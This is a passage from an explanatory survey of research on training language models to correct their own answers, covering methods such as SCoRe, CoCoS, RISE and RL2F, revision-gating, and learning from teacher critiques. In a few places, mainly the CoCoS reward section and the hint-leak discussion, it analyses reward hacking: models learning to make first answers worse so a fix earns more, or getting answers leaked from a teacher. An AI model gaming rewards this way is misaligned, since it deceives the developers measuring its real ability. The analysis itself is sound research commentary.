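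Kumar and colleagues take this as evidence that a model has to train on its own fresh drafts. They may well be right, but the two tests also differ in other ways. Every PaLM 2 program was faulty, so the model didn't have to decide whether to make a change and couldn't break a correct one. The faulty programs also came from the collection used in training, whereas HumanEval was new to the model. A fairer comparison would have used a mix of correct and faulty PaLM 2 programs from HumanEval.

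The result still matters for anyone testing a corrector, because a high score on a fixed set of faulty drafts is weak evidence that a model can improve its own work. A developer who wants a separate corrector for another model's drafts may not need anything as elaborate as SCoRe.

### Revising or starting afresh

Kumar and colleagues also found that revising answers improved the model's accuracy more than making additional independent attempts. With 32 answers per maths problem and a majority vote, accuracy rose by 7.4 points when all 32 answers were independent, and by 10.5 points when the model wrote 16 answers and revised each one once.

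The evidence from RISE, a slightly earlier method, is mixed. In *Recursive Introspection*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a model attempt a problem several times in a row, then replaced its next attempt with a better one, either from a stronger model or from the best of 16 attempts by the model itself. They fine-tuned the model on these sequences, giving more weight to higher-scoring answers, and in some runs repeated the whole process with new attempts. The table shows GSM8K accuracy after training, with a majority vote used in both five-answer columns.

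| Model | Source of better answers | One answer | Five fresh answers | Five successive answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stronger model | 37.3% | 51.0% | 55.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Stronger model | 35.3% | 50.6% | 59.2% |
| Mistral 7B | Itself | 36.8% | 44.4% | 39.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Itself | 65.6% | 80.7% | 73.8% |

When models learned from a stronger model's answers, revising beat starting afresh by 4 to 9 points. When they learned only from their own answers, revising did 5 to 7 points worse than starting afresh. Qu and colleagues attribute the worse result to running only one round of self-taught training, and suggest that more rounds or full reinforcement learning might help.

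To learn to correct itself, Llama 2 had to be trained on the stronger model's answers as replacements for its own failed attempts. When the researchers trained it to produce the same answers in a single attempt, five successive answers scored 34.0%, compared with 42.2% for five fresh ones.

### Small models need a different reward

SCoRe's first stage assumes that the model will sometimes change its answer. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, found that very small models rarely do. When Qwen2.5 1.5B's second program was wrong, it was nearly identical to the first in 93% of cases, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

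On this model, training collapsed in SCoRe's first stage and the reward fell to zero. The model's first and second programs were so alike that keeping the first from changing also limited changes to the second. To test this explanation, Cho and colleagues fine-tuned the model beforehand to write a second program that differed from its first, and training no longer collapsed.

Their own method, CoCoS, drops the strong penalty on the first answer and scores both answers together:

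R = γ × r₁ + (r₂ − r₁)

Each r is the share of tests passed, and γ (gamma) controls how much a good first answer counts. For programs that pass either all tests or none, the outcomes score as follows:

| First program → second program | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right → wrong | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Right → right | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

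With γ at 0, the model learned to make its first program worse, an incentive that SCoRe's separate credit avoids. With γ at 1, only the second program counts, and the model again left its answers unchanged. Cho and colleagues chose a γ of 0.5.

Even at 0.5, a correction earns twice as much reward as a program that is correct both times. A correct first program increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct second program by more than 50 percentage points. It did in the reported results, where about 96% of correct first programs stayed correct and the model fixed only 20% of the wrong ones. But if a model became very good at fixing its mistakes, this reward would encourage it to make them. One of the published corrections only changes a function's name to the one the tests specified. Using the wrong name and then fixing it earns 1, while using the correct name both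 times earns 0.5. A single example can't show whether the model had learned to exploit this.

With CoCoS, Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 45.0% on MBPP with its first programs and 54.2% after revising them. When Cho and colleagues trained only the second answer, the scores were 46.4% and 48.6%. The gain from revision varied between models, from 2.2 points for Llama 3.2 1B to 12.2 for DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B.

### Planted errors are not like real ones

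Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute. A more convenient method would be to plant errors in correct solutions and train a model to notice them. Wu, Kapur and colleagues tested this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (December 2025), using three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers and solving small Sudoku puzzles.

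In a fifth of the training solutions, one to four steps were replaced with wrong ones. One such solution gives the sum of 9872 and 86380 as 106252. The next line is "Ah! I made a mistake", followed by the correct sum, 96252. The model learned to produce the admission and the correct step, but not the error.

The researchers studied real mistakes to plant realistic ones. For multiplication, they checked 100 real errors from each model, and their program could reproduce 95–99% of them exactly. Yet training on planted errors raised multiplication accuracy by less than 5 points. On Sudoku, two models gained about 10 points and the third did not improve.

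The models had mainly learned to spot planted errors. To test this, Wu and colleagues cut off a solution just after an error and let the model continue. Gemma 3 1B noticed 83% of planted multiplication errors, but only 20% of errors made by a copy of the model that had trained on clean solutions. For Qwen2.5 on Sudoku, the rate fell from 94% to 8%. The 95–99% coverage, however, was measured only for multiplication. Qwen noticed 78% of real multiplication errors but corrected only 40%. In a quarter of the cases it failed to correct, it repeated the original mistake.

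A likely reason is that the same wrong sum is harder to notice in some places than in others. An error planted at random usually falls on a step the model would have got right, so it looks wrong to the model. The model makes its own errors where it finds the wrong result most plausible, and it will probably still find that result plausible one line later. Wu and colleagues think this helps explain why reinforcement learning on a model's own mistakes works. They did not run reinforcement learning on these tasks, so the comparison is indirect.

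### Reasoning models correct themselves before they answer

In 2025, research shifted from revising a finished answer to correcting mistakes within a single, longer response. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out a long chain of thought, and reinforcement learning rewards them based on the final answer. Within that chain, they often recheck a step and try a different approach.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *S²R*, taught small models a simple form of self-correction. The model writes a solution and checks it, then tries again if it judges the solution wrong and stops otherwise. They began with supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand examples built from the model's own failed attempts, each followed by a check, with a correct solution at the end. The model was trained to produce the checks and the final solution, but not the failed attempts. They then applied reinforcement learning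 in two versions, one with a reward for only the last solution and the other with a reward for every solution and check.

For Qwen2.5-Math 7B, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 51.0% to 81.6% after the supervised stage and to 84.4% after reinforcement learning on the last solution. Most of the first gain probably came from teaching a base maths model to answer questions properly, since fine-tuning on the same number of long reasoning examples from another model reached 80.2% and Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scores 83.2%. On Llama 3.1 8B, which was already instruction-tuned, the supervised stage added only 1.6 points and reinforcement learning another 5.4. Reinforcement learning also made the Qwen model fix more wrong answers and change fewer right answers to wrong ones.

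How a model checks its work also matters. Models asked to verify an answer tend to solve the problem again and then approve their original answer. Qwen caught 57% of its wrong first answers this way. When Ma and colleagues used checks written without solving the problem again, Qwen caught 68% but also rejected more right answers.

Large reasoning models are much better at recovering from a mistake. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) let each model begin a solution, had another model plant an error in it, and then let the first model continue. They also tested continuations of solutions that a different model had begun. These are the GSM8K results:

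| Model | No planted error | Error in own solution | Error in another model's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning) | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 lost little accuracy, but it is by far the largest of these models. QwQ recovered well only when the solution was written in its own style, so part of what it had learned seems tied to that style. The ordinary models sometimes recovered too, using phrases like "Wait a minute". Silver and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning strengthens an ability that models already have.

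Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, reached a similar conclusion by placing the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own response. A model's "blind spot" is the share of its accuracy that it loses when the error appears to be its own. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the user made the mistake, but 20% of the time when it seems to have made the mistake itself, has a blind spot of 1 − 20/80 = 75%. Fourteen non-reasoning models had an average blind spot of 64.5%, while reasoning models had almost none. Adding "Wait" after the error removed most of the blind spot and improved DeepSeek-V3 from 56.7% to 90.2%, almost level with DeepSeek-R1 at 90.8%.

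Reinforcement learning may not be necessary for this result. Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning from other models, and the blind spot shrank by 76%. But these tests use planted errors, and Wu and colleagues' models also learned to detect planted errors without becoming good at detecting real ones. When Tsui presented errors that models had really made as a user's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. The large improvements on planted errors therefore probably overstate how well models correct themselves in practice.

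Asking Gemini 1.5 Flash to revise its finished answers made them worse, but this doesn't have to happen with reasoning models. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of several correction methods, found that models like DeepSeek-R1 improved consistently over repeated revisions, though each round added less. Not every model trained to reason corrects itself well. For example, the image model that Ding and colleagues studied in 2026 still almost never corrected itself spontaneously.

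### A request that never changes

None of this training includes an outside critique. SCoRe and CoCoS use the same instruction to revise for every draft. RISE tells the model that its answer is wrong, also in fixed words. Reasoning models write their own doubts and checks. A message that never changes can't help the model predict which revision will earn a reward, so training doesn't reward close attention to the message.

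Cho and colleagues tested their models with five rewordings of the instruction, and accuracy after revision fell by only 0.8 points on average. This suggests the models are reliable when the wording changes, but all the rewordings asked for the same thing, so the test doesn't show whether the models could act on a message with new information.

The same researchers also gave critiques from GPT-4.1 to the untrained Qwen2.5 1.5B. With these critiques, the model fixed its answers on 7.0% of all problems, compared with 1.4% after a simple request to revise. But it also made correct answers wrong on 9.0% of problems, compared with 0.6%, so revising with the critiques lowered its accuracy from 43.8% to 41.8%. The trained models received only the fixed instruction, so it is unknown whether training in self-correction would have helped them use GPT-4.1's critiques better.

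## How does a model learn when to leave an answer alone?

A model that revises without outside feedback doesn't know which of its answers are wrong, so every revision risks spoiling a right one. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, f the fix rate and b the break rate. Revising every answer adds f × (1 − a) to accuracy through fixes and takes away b × a through breaks. It therefore pays only if

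f × (1 − a) > b × a, or equivalently a < f / (f + b)

The fraction on the right is the break-even accuracy. A model that is right more often than this does better by keeping all its first answers.

In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Flash at first fixed about 10% of its wrong answers to maths problems and broke about 30% of its right ones. Its break-even accuracy, above which revision does more harm than good, was therefore 24%. Its first answers were right 52.6% of the time, so revision lowered its accuracy. After SCoRe training, 60.0% of first answers were right, and revision changed 5.8% of all answers from wrong to right and 1.4% from right to wrong. The model thus fixed 14.5% of its wrong answers (5.8/40.0) and broke 2.3% of its right ones (1.4/60.0), which raised its break-even accuracy to 86%.

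Even these rates would lower a stronger model's accuracy. If it were right on 900 of 1,000 problems, it would fix about 14 of its 100 wrong answers and break 21 of its 900 right ones. The rates would probably change, because a stronger model's remaining mistakes are harder to fix and it may break fewer right answers. But a model that starts with more right answers needs a lower break rate for revision to help.

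*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) derives the same condition and applies it to 29 open-weight models. Llama 3.1 8B started at 17% accuracy on the maths set GSM8K. It fixed 35% of its wrong answers and changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones, which raised its accuracy by 25.5 points. Llama 3.1 70B started at 89% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts. It also fixed 35% of its wrong answers and changed only 5% of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy fell by 1.1 points because it had far more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix.

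The 17% is suspiciously low. Han, Di and colleagues (2026) found in *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* that the same small model solved 42.8% of MATH-500, which is much harder. Limits on format or length may have spoiled many of the model's first answers in Zhang's test. If so, some of the "fixes" just gave it a second chance to write the answer out.

People seem to be better than models at deciding when to leave an answer alone. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, gave people and models the same multiple-choice maths questions and let both reconsider their answers. (This is not the Tao who led the ExecCritic study.) People's average accuracy rose from 83.0% to 88.0%, while that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, fell from 82.9% to 81.5%. People revised less often than the models, but more of their revisions helped. The paper argues that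 the models fail because rereading one's own answer adds no information about the right one. This can't be the whole explanation, because the people received no new information either.

### What would a perfect decision be worth?

Experiments by Welleck and colleagues give an estimate of how much it helps to know which drafts to leave alone. Their corrector raised accuracy on GSM8K from 8.57% to 21.26% when it revised every draft, and to 24.22% when it revised only the wrong ones, a difference of about 3 points. The corrector revised the wrong drafts identically in both runs, so the whole difference comes from right drafts that it made wrong. It must have done this to about 35% of the right drafts (2.96/8.57), but the damage was small because so few drafts were right to begin with.

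Deciding perfectly when to revise would raise accuracy by b × a over revising everything. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, this gain was 15.8 points before SCoRe training and 1.4 points after. The trained model failed to correct more than 85% of its wrong answers, so its main remaining weakness on maths was finding the right answer, not deciding when to revise.

On the programming tasks in HumanEval, SCoRe raised the fix rate from 17% to 32% but lowered the break rate only from 9% to 6%. Most of the improvement in revision there came from more fixes, whereas on maths it came from fewer breaks.

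### Training on answers that should stay the same

The simplest way to teach a model to leave right answers alone is to include right answers in the training data and have the model repeat them. In fine-tuning experiments by Kumar and colleagues, this affected both how often the model corrected wrong answers and how often it changed right answers to wrong ones.

| Training | Fix rate | Break rate | Break-even accuracy |
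|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 30% | 24% |
| Successful corrections | 12% | 35% | 25% |
| The same, plus right answers kept right | 6% | 4% | 58% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 11% | 7% | 62% |
| The same, plus right answers kept right | 0% | 0% | none |
| SCoRe | 14.5% | 2.3% | 86% |

Adding right answers to the successful corrections cut the break rate from 35% to 4%, but it also halved the fix rate, because the model became less likely to change any answer. Training on the paired data alone cut the break rate to 7% but hardly changed the fix rate. Adding right answers to the paired data made the model stop changing its answers altogether. SCoRe had the highest fix rate of all, and the lowest break rate of any version that still changed its answers.

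A model that never changes an answer never turns a right answer wrong, so a test that reports only these breaks would rank it first. Zhang found a similar case in OLMo 3 7B, which had 533 right answers out of 1,319 both before and after revision, breaking none of them and fixing none of the 786 wrong ones. Its instructions were to keep its answer unless it found a definite contradiction, and the program kept the old answer by default unless the model's output clearly indicated a change.

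Training examples of what to keep can be essential. *When Should Diffusion Language Models Reconsider Their Commitments?* (2026) studies models that fill in the words of a text in any order and can return to words they have already written. A model trained on both corrections and correct words to keep reached 44.05% accuracy. A separate model trained without the words to keep reached 7.51% and made almost twice as many changes per response.

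In Han and colleagues' fine-tuning data, the model writes an answer and then critiques it. The example ends there if the critique confirms that the answer is right, and continues with a revision if it finds an error. The model therefore learns to stop after a favourable critique, which is a more specific lesson than copying right answers. It doesn't learn to write the wrong drafts, because the training loss excludes their tokens and they serve only as context.

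### Rewards that punish breaks

SCoRe's bonus punishes a break as heavily as it rewards a fix, but it treats an unnecessary rewrite of a right answer the same as leaving it alone. In a small preliminary study, Han and colleagues found that more than 90% of the revisions in long chains of reasoning left a right answer right or a wrong one wrong. They therefore also penalise revisions that achieve nothing. Their revision reward ranks the outcomes in this order:

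1. The revision fixes a wrong answer.
2. The revision fails to fix a wrong answer (a mild penalty).
3. The model revises a right answer and it stays right.
4. The revision breaks a right answer.

The model scores 0 on this scale if it doesn't revise, so it may learn to leave even wrong answers alone. Suppose, using invented values, that a successful fix scores 1 and a failed fix scores −0.2. A model that knows its answer is wrong then gains from revising only if p − 0.2 × (1 − p) > 0, where p is its chance of success, so p has to be above 1 in 6. The SCoRe model's fix rate of 14.5% is below this, so under this reward alone it would do best never to revise. Han and colleagues also reward a correct final answer, which lowers the threshold.

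Across eight benchmarks, Qwen2.5 7B's average accuracy was 43.6% before training, 46.6% after standard reinforcement learning, and 48.0% after the full method. Fine-tuning on the structured examples alone lowered the average to 39.2%, and the final stage, which introduced the revision reward, added about 4 points. These figures include better first answers, so they don't show how much the model's decisions about when to revise improved. The method also shortened outputs by up to 50% compared with other reasoning methods.

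Some tasks have no single right answer to use for counting fixes and breaks. *ManimCode* (2026), a system that writes programs for educational animations, instead compares each revision with the original. If the original program produces a video and the revision doesn't, the revision scores −1. If both work, a reward model compares them twice, once in each order, so that it can't favour whichever comes first.

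### Letting another model choose

A developer can also leave the revising model as it is and train a second model to decide which drafts to revise. Havrilla and colleagues needed this because rewriting every draft raised accuracy on GSM8K by at most one point. Their corrector, a 13-billion-parameter model, fixed 28% of wrong drafts by rewriting them from the beginning, so it must also have broken nearly a quarter of the right ones.

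One approach is to keep the draft as an option. A scoring model, trained to predict whether a solution ends in the right answer, chooses between the draft, a full rewrite and a continuation from the predicted error. This raised accuracy from 53% to 65%. At least one revision was right for 41% of the wrong drafts, so always choosing correctly would have raised accuracy to about 72%. The scoring model judged 85% of final answers correctly. Another model was better at locating errors but judged only 80% of final answers correctly, so the method used a different model for each job.

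This approach has to generate every revision before choosing. Shridhar, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *The ART of LLM Refinement*, added a decision before the revision as well. ART stands for "Ask, Refine, and Trust":

1. A small model called the Asker reads the problem and the draft, lists the questions that a solution has to answer, and checks whether the draft answers them.
2. If it doesn't, the large model revises the draft, usually with the Asker's questions as a guide.
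3. A second small model, the Truster, compares the draft with the revision and keeps the better one.

In one example, a customer spends $43 and has $4 in rewards and an $8 coupon. The draft subtracts the coupon but leaves out the rewards, so it gives $35 instead of $31. When the large model checks its own draft, it judges the reasoning correct. The Asker generates questions about the rewards, the coupon and the final price, and concludes that the draft doesn't answer all of them.

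To train the Asker, the researchers had the large model solve each training problem five times and labelled every wrong solution as needing revision. They placed the questions, which came with the dataset, before each label. The Truster learned from pairs of right and wrong solutions. These are the results on GSM8K with an Asker and a Truster of 13 billion parameters each:

| Large model | First answer | Own decision to revise | Asker decides | Truster chooses |
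|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 59.7% | 59.8% | 62.7% | 63.9% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 77.7% | 78.5% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| GPT-4 | 91.9% | not tested | 93.7% | 94.1% |

Some of the gain may come from the questions, which correspond to the steps of a correct solution and so give the large model hints. But in one run, a 7-billion-parameter Asker chose which answers to revise and ChatGPT did not receive the questions. ChatGPT's accuracy still reached 80.9%, compared with 78.2% when it chose for itself, so the Asker's choices alone seem to have helped. For both Llama 2 70B and ChatGPT, revising about 30–35% of answers worked best, and revising all of them was worse than revising none.

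The Asker needed the questions to decide whether to revise. When Shridhar and colleagues trained it to answer only "yes" or "no", it never chose to revise. They compare this to models' tendency to prefer their own answers, but the Asker was judging another model's answers. It may have learned that most drafts are right, which would make "no" the safest guess when it couldn't tell whether a draft was wrong.

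Zhang tested a way to decide when to revise that takes less compute. A simple classifier, called a gate, uses signals such as the model's confidence in its first answer to determine whether the model should revise it. The results vary widely. Corr2Cause, in the table, tests whether a model can tell if given correlations support a causal claim.

| Model and task | Keep every answer | Revise every answer | Gate decides |
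|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, Corr2Cause | 81.7% | 40.4% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

The gate made a harmful revision procedure useful for Qwen2.5 7B. Changing a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question always corrects it, so the only decision is when to change an answer. For Qwen3-Coder, the gate eliminated the entire 27.6-point gain from revision. A developer therefore has to compare a gate with both keeping every first answer and accepting every revision. A developer who compared it only with first answers would credit the gate with gains that come from revision. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the surviving records don't show for every model that the test examples were separate from those used to build the gate.

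### Building the decision into the model

*ReVISE* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2025) trained a single model to decide, as part of its output, whether to revise its answer. After each answer, the model writes a marker that either ends the response or begins a revision. On the grooming problem, it should stop after answering 20 and revise after answering 1200.

Training uses pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. In the first stage, the model learns only whether to output a marker for stopping or one for revising. Stopping is preferred after a right answer, and revising after a wrong one. In the second stage, the preferred output after a wrong answer is the revision marker followed by the reference solution. Llama 3.2 1B scored 28.1% on GSM8K with two stages, but only 22.6% when it learned to choose the marker and revise the answer at the same time. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 22.1%, or 26.2%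 when the data included the model's own correct solutions.

The two-stage model was still mediocre at judging its own answers. Given one right and one wrong answer, it rated the right one higher about 76% of the time, compared with 71% for the model trained in one stage. Learning to correct answers in the second stage slightly weakened this ability.

ReVISE also compares revising a draft with answering again from scratch. In this control, when the model chose to revise, Lee and colleagues discarded the draft and had the model write a new answer. Revising the draft gave better results. The comparison somewhat favours revision, because the new answers were randomly sampled while the revisions used the most likely word at each step, which is often more accurate for a small model.

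*A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2025) moved the decision even earlier. (Jinyi Han is the first author of both papers.) Its method, PASR, lets a model revise its reasoning at any point while writing, before committing to an answer. The model can mark a passage as a revision and continue from there, or never revise at all.

There is no finished draft to compare with, so the researchers compare the revised response's score with the average score of several sampled answers written without revision. The revision part of the reward is +1 if the revised response is clearly better, −1 if it is clearly worse and −0.5 if it is about the same. Like a retry control, this ensures that the model gains nothing from revising if it would have done equally well without it.

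Qwen3 8B's average score across ten sets of tasks rose from 60.9% to 69.1%, while it wrote 41.6% less text. Qwen2.5 7B's average rose from 55.9% to 61.7%, but only to 56.2% when training rewarded every revision regardless of its effect, which led the model to make unnecessary revisions.

The paper's most striking figure is hard to interpret. Of 384 questions, the original model got 267 wrong, and PASR reportedly corrected 235 of these while leaving most right answers unchanged. That would mean it fixed 88% of the errors and reached a final accuracy of perhaps 90%, far above either model's average. The sample may be unusual, and the "first answers" came from the original model, so the trained model was answering the questions afresh rather than revising those drafts.

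### Can a model be cautious without being stubborn?

A model that keeps its right answers can look cautious even if it would keep wrong ones too. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), a short note naming the right answer corrected 80.2% of a model's wrong answers when the model could not see its earlier response, but only 23.3% when it could see its earlier reasoning and answer. Seeing its own right answer also made the model less likely to follow bad advice, so the same mechanism was preserving both right and wrong answers.

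There is some evidence that training could encourage a model to correct wrong answers without also encouraging it to abandon right ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) looked for a single tendency to change answers inside three small models. It trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict which wrong answers the model would correct when challenged, and then used the probe to predict which right answers the model would abandon. When the models could write long replies, the probe added nothing to what their confidence in the first answer already predicted. Correcting wrong answers and abandoning right ones therefore don't seem to depend on one shared signal in that setting.

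The content of the feedback also matters. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, a note with sound reasons for the right answer corrected 71.4% of wrong answers even when the model could see its own earlier reasoning. The note without reasons corrected about a third as many.

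## Does practice with a teacher's critiques build a general skill?

A note with sound reasons can get a model to change an answer it would otherwise keep, so a model might get better at using such notes with practice. Google DeepMind published two papers in February 2026 that tried this. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook et al., 2026) describes a method called RL2F, for "Reinforcement Learning with Language Feedback". *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (Cook, Antognini et al., 2026) names its method after a term from child psychology for learning how to learn from other people. The methods are nearly the same, and all five people who wrote the social meta-learning paper also worked on RL2F, so neither paper is an independent check on the other.

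### One dialogue, step by step

Both methods turn a problem with a checkable answer into a conversation:

1. The student model reads the problem. The teacher model reads it too, along with private information such as the correct answer or test results.
2. The student answers, and a program checks the answer.
3. If the answer is right, the dialogue ends and the student earns a reward of 1.
4. If it is wrong, the teacher writes a hint about the mistake without giving the answer. The student reads the conversation so far and tries again.
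5. If the student runs out of turns, the reward is 0.
6. Training then makes the student's replies more likely if they came from dialogues with above-average rewards. The teacher's weights don't change.

Cook and colleagues ran eight dialogues for each problem and scored each one by this formula:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of the eight succeed, those two have an advantage of 1.73 and the other six have −0.58. They also discounted later successes by a factor of 0.7 per turn, so a right answer on the fourth attempt is worth about a third as much as one on the first. This removes any incentive to start with a wrong answer.

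The teacher can be a copy of the student because it needs more information but no greater ability. Suppose the student answers 1200 to the grooming problem. A teacher given the correct answer, 20, can detect that the student is off by a factor of 60 and look for a missing conversion from minutes to hours. Without the answer, the same model might miss the error. Developers can therefore produce large numbers of critiques without relying on people or a stronger model.

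However, the reward has no term for using the hint. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, point out that such an objective would still work if meaningless text replaced the feedback, and that a model might learn to ignore the feedback. The student has more to gain from reading hints when the problems are hard. If it has a 70% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will succeed within four attempts 99% of the time without reading any hints. If its chance is only 5%, it will succeed within four attempts 19% of the time without hints, but 79% of the time if hints raise its chance to 40% on each attempt after the first.

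### What Gemini learned from maths dialogues

Klissarov and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 reasoning model, with RL2F on a private set of hard maths questions. On HardMath2, a set of graduate-level applied maths problems, the trained model came close to the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro when both had a teacher. They then tested it on three other kinds of task, again with a teacher that had access to the answer or the test results. For comparison, they trained another copy of Flash with ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts.

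| Task | Before training | Single-attempt training | RL2F |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI (grid puzzles) | 20.47 | 20.47 | 23.56 |
| Codeforces (programming) | 33.33 | 32.77 | 37.03 |
| Linguini (unfamiliar languages) | 42.00 | 42.35 | 56.00 |
| Average | 31.93 | 31.86 | 38.86 |

Single-attempt training on maths had no effect on the average, while RL2F raised it by 7 points. Two thirds of that rise came from Linguini. Cupiał and colleagues varied what the teacher knew in experiments with untrained Gemma 4 models. Showing the teacher the answers raised the students' final accuracy on Linguini from 19.5% to 46.3%, but on ARC-AGI-1 only from 36.2% to 40.8%. Retrying without feedback also helped least on Linguini. So RL2F helped most on the task where hints can help most and retrying alone helps least, which is indirect evidence that the model had learned to use hints.

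The hints may also have given too much away. Klissarov and colleagues checked for leaks using a text search and a language model's judgement, and flagged only 0.3% of cases. But they ran this check on models as released, before RL2F training. Because that training rewards the student for solving the problem, it could also reinforce getting the answer from the teacher, so the check would need to be repeated with trained students.

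The published dialogues include at least one good example of a model using a critique. The student had to find an approximate solution to an equation near the ends of an interval, and the teacher objected that one term, −2y, did not belong in the student's simplified equation. The student first wrote that its equation "seems correct based on my previous analysis". It then tried a different scaling, found that the term vanished, concluded that the teacher was right and solved the problem. In a separate dialogue about the same problem, the untrained model acknowledged the teacher's comments but went back to its earlier solution. The comparison is imperfect because the two models made different mistakes and so received different hints.

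### Ten tasks without a teacher

Klissarov and colleagues also tested the maths-trained model on ten tasks that take several turns but involve no teacher, such as Wordle, poker and mazes. It beat both the untrained model and the single-attempt version on seven of them. The largest gains over the untrained model were on a puzzle about sorting words into groups (53.00 to 72.00) and on mazes (75.00 to 87.50). Several other gains were tiny, such as 69.34 to 69.61 on film recommendations. The model got worse at code editing (21.33 to 18.67) and slightly worse at word chaining. It improved from 17.92 to 26.42 on circuit decoding, but the single-attempt version reached 31.85.

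The average gain is nearly 5 points. (The printed averages, 46.92 and 51.65, don't match the rows, which average 48.77 and 53.54, but the gain is about the same either way.) These tasks contain no critiques, so the gain isn't evidence that the model uses critiques better. Training in dialogue may have taught it to take account of earlier moves or to change its approach when something fails, which are useful but different skills.

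The drop in code editing is some evidence against a general skill, because editing existing programs is closer to a corrector's job than playing poker is.

### From four turns to ten, and from maths to code

Cook and colleagues mainly used a smaller open model, Gemma 3 12B. They trained it on 2,000 olympiad problems with at most four answers per dialogue, then tested it on 500 other problems with up to ten answers. Its lead over a model trained on single attempts kept growing after the fourth turn. Fine-tuning on successful dialogues also helped, but less than reinforcement learning.

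Four-turn dialogues involve more text than single answers, so the researchers trained another single-attempt version with four times as many answers per problem. It matched the dialogue-trained model on the first answer but fell behind on later ones, so the extra computation in training does not explain the result. The experiment does not measure how the models would compare if both simply retried at test time.

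Training transferred between maths and programming in both directions. The model trained on maths solved more programming problems over several turns with a teacher that could see test results, although its first attempts were about as good as before. A model trained on programming problems benefited more from dialogues about maths.

The teacher's strength mattered more at test time than in training. An untrained student did better when a stronger model taught it at test time. Retrying can't explain that, since the student had the same number of turns with every teacher. But when Cook and colleagues varied the teacher used in training and tested all the students with the same one, the choice made much less difference. They conclude that a student can learn from a teacher no stronger than itself, which would make training less expensive. Another possible explanation is that the student mostly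 learns to try something else, so the content of the hints hardly matters in training.

After each of the teacher's hints, Cook and colleagues calculated the model's loss on the correct answer, which is lower when the model assigns that answer a higher probability. The loss fell over the conversation for a model fine-tuned on successful ten-turn dialogues, but showed no clear trend for the original model. Because the loss depends directly on the probability of the correct answer, lucky guesses can't inflate the apparent improvement. However, the loss could also fall because each failed attempt rules something out, and only a run with unrelated hints would separate this effect from learning from the teacher.

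### When the user supplies the details one at a time

The most convincing result comes from Lost-in-Conversation, a benchmark in which the student can't succeed by retrying the original question. It splits a problem into pieces and reveals one per turn, like a user who doesn't explain everything at the start. If the grooming problem were split this way, the user might first ask how many hours Jennifer spends grooming her dogs, then give the number of dogs, the minutes per dog and the number of days in later messages.

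These are the results for Gemma 3 12B on the maths part, after different kinds of training on complete olympiad problems:

| Training | Whole problem at once | One piece at a time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 62.7% |
| Fine-tuning on single answers | 92.5% | 63.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on single answers | 94.4% | 63.7% |
| Fine-tuning on successful dialogues | 93.2% | 67.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on dialogues | 94.1% | 69.9% |

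All the versions did about equally well when they had the whole problem, so better maths ability can't explain the 7-point gain in the last row. Practice with a teacher made the model better at combining information from several messages, even though it had practised only on problems that were complete from the start. It still scored 24 points lower when the details came gradually.

However, a new detail differs from a critique. To do well here, a model has to stop repeating an answer it gave too early and use all the information it has been given. It doesn't have to understand an objection to a particular step or decide which parts of a draft to keep.

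Cook and colleagues improved the model further by teaching it to ask questions. Before the reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned it on dialogues in which a question sometimes replaced a wrong answer. To make these questions useful, they let the model see the teacher's private information while writing them. After this training, the model was more than five times as likely to ask for clarification on the gradually revealed problems, and it made far fewer premature attempts. Without this preparation, the model was slow to learn that asking questions helps.

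### Better listening or better retrying?

In most of the other results, a problem counts as solved once any answer in the dialogue is right, and the dialogue stops there. This favours a model that tries many different answers. Suppose each new attempt has a 20% chance of success. A model that always repeats its first answer will stay at 20%, while one that makes ten independent attempts will reach 89%. Even if neither model uses the teacher's hints, the gap between them widens with every turn, as it did for RL2F and social meta-learning.

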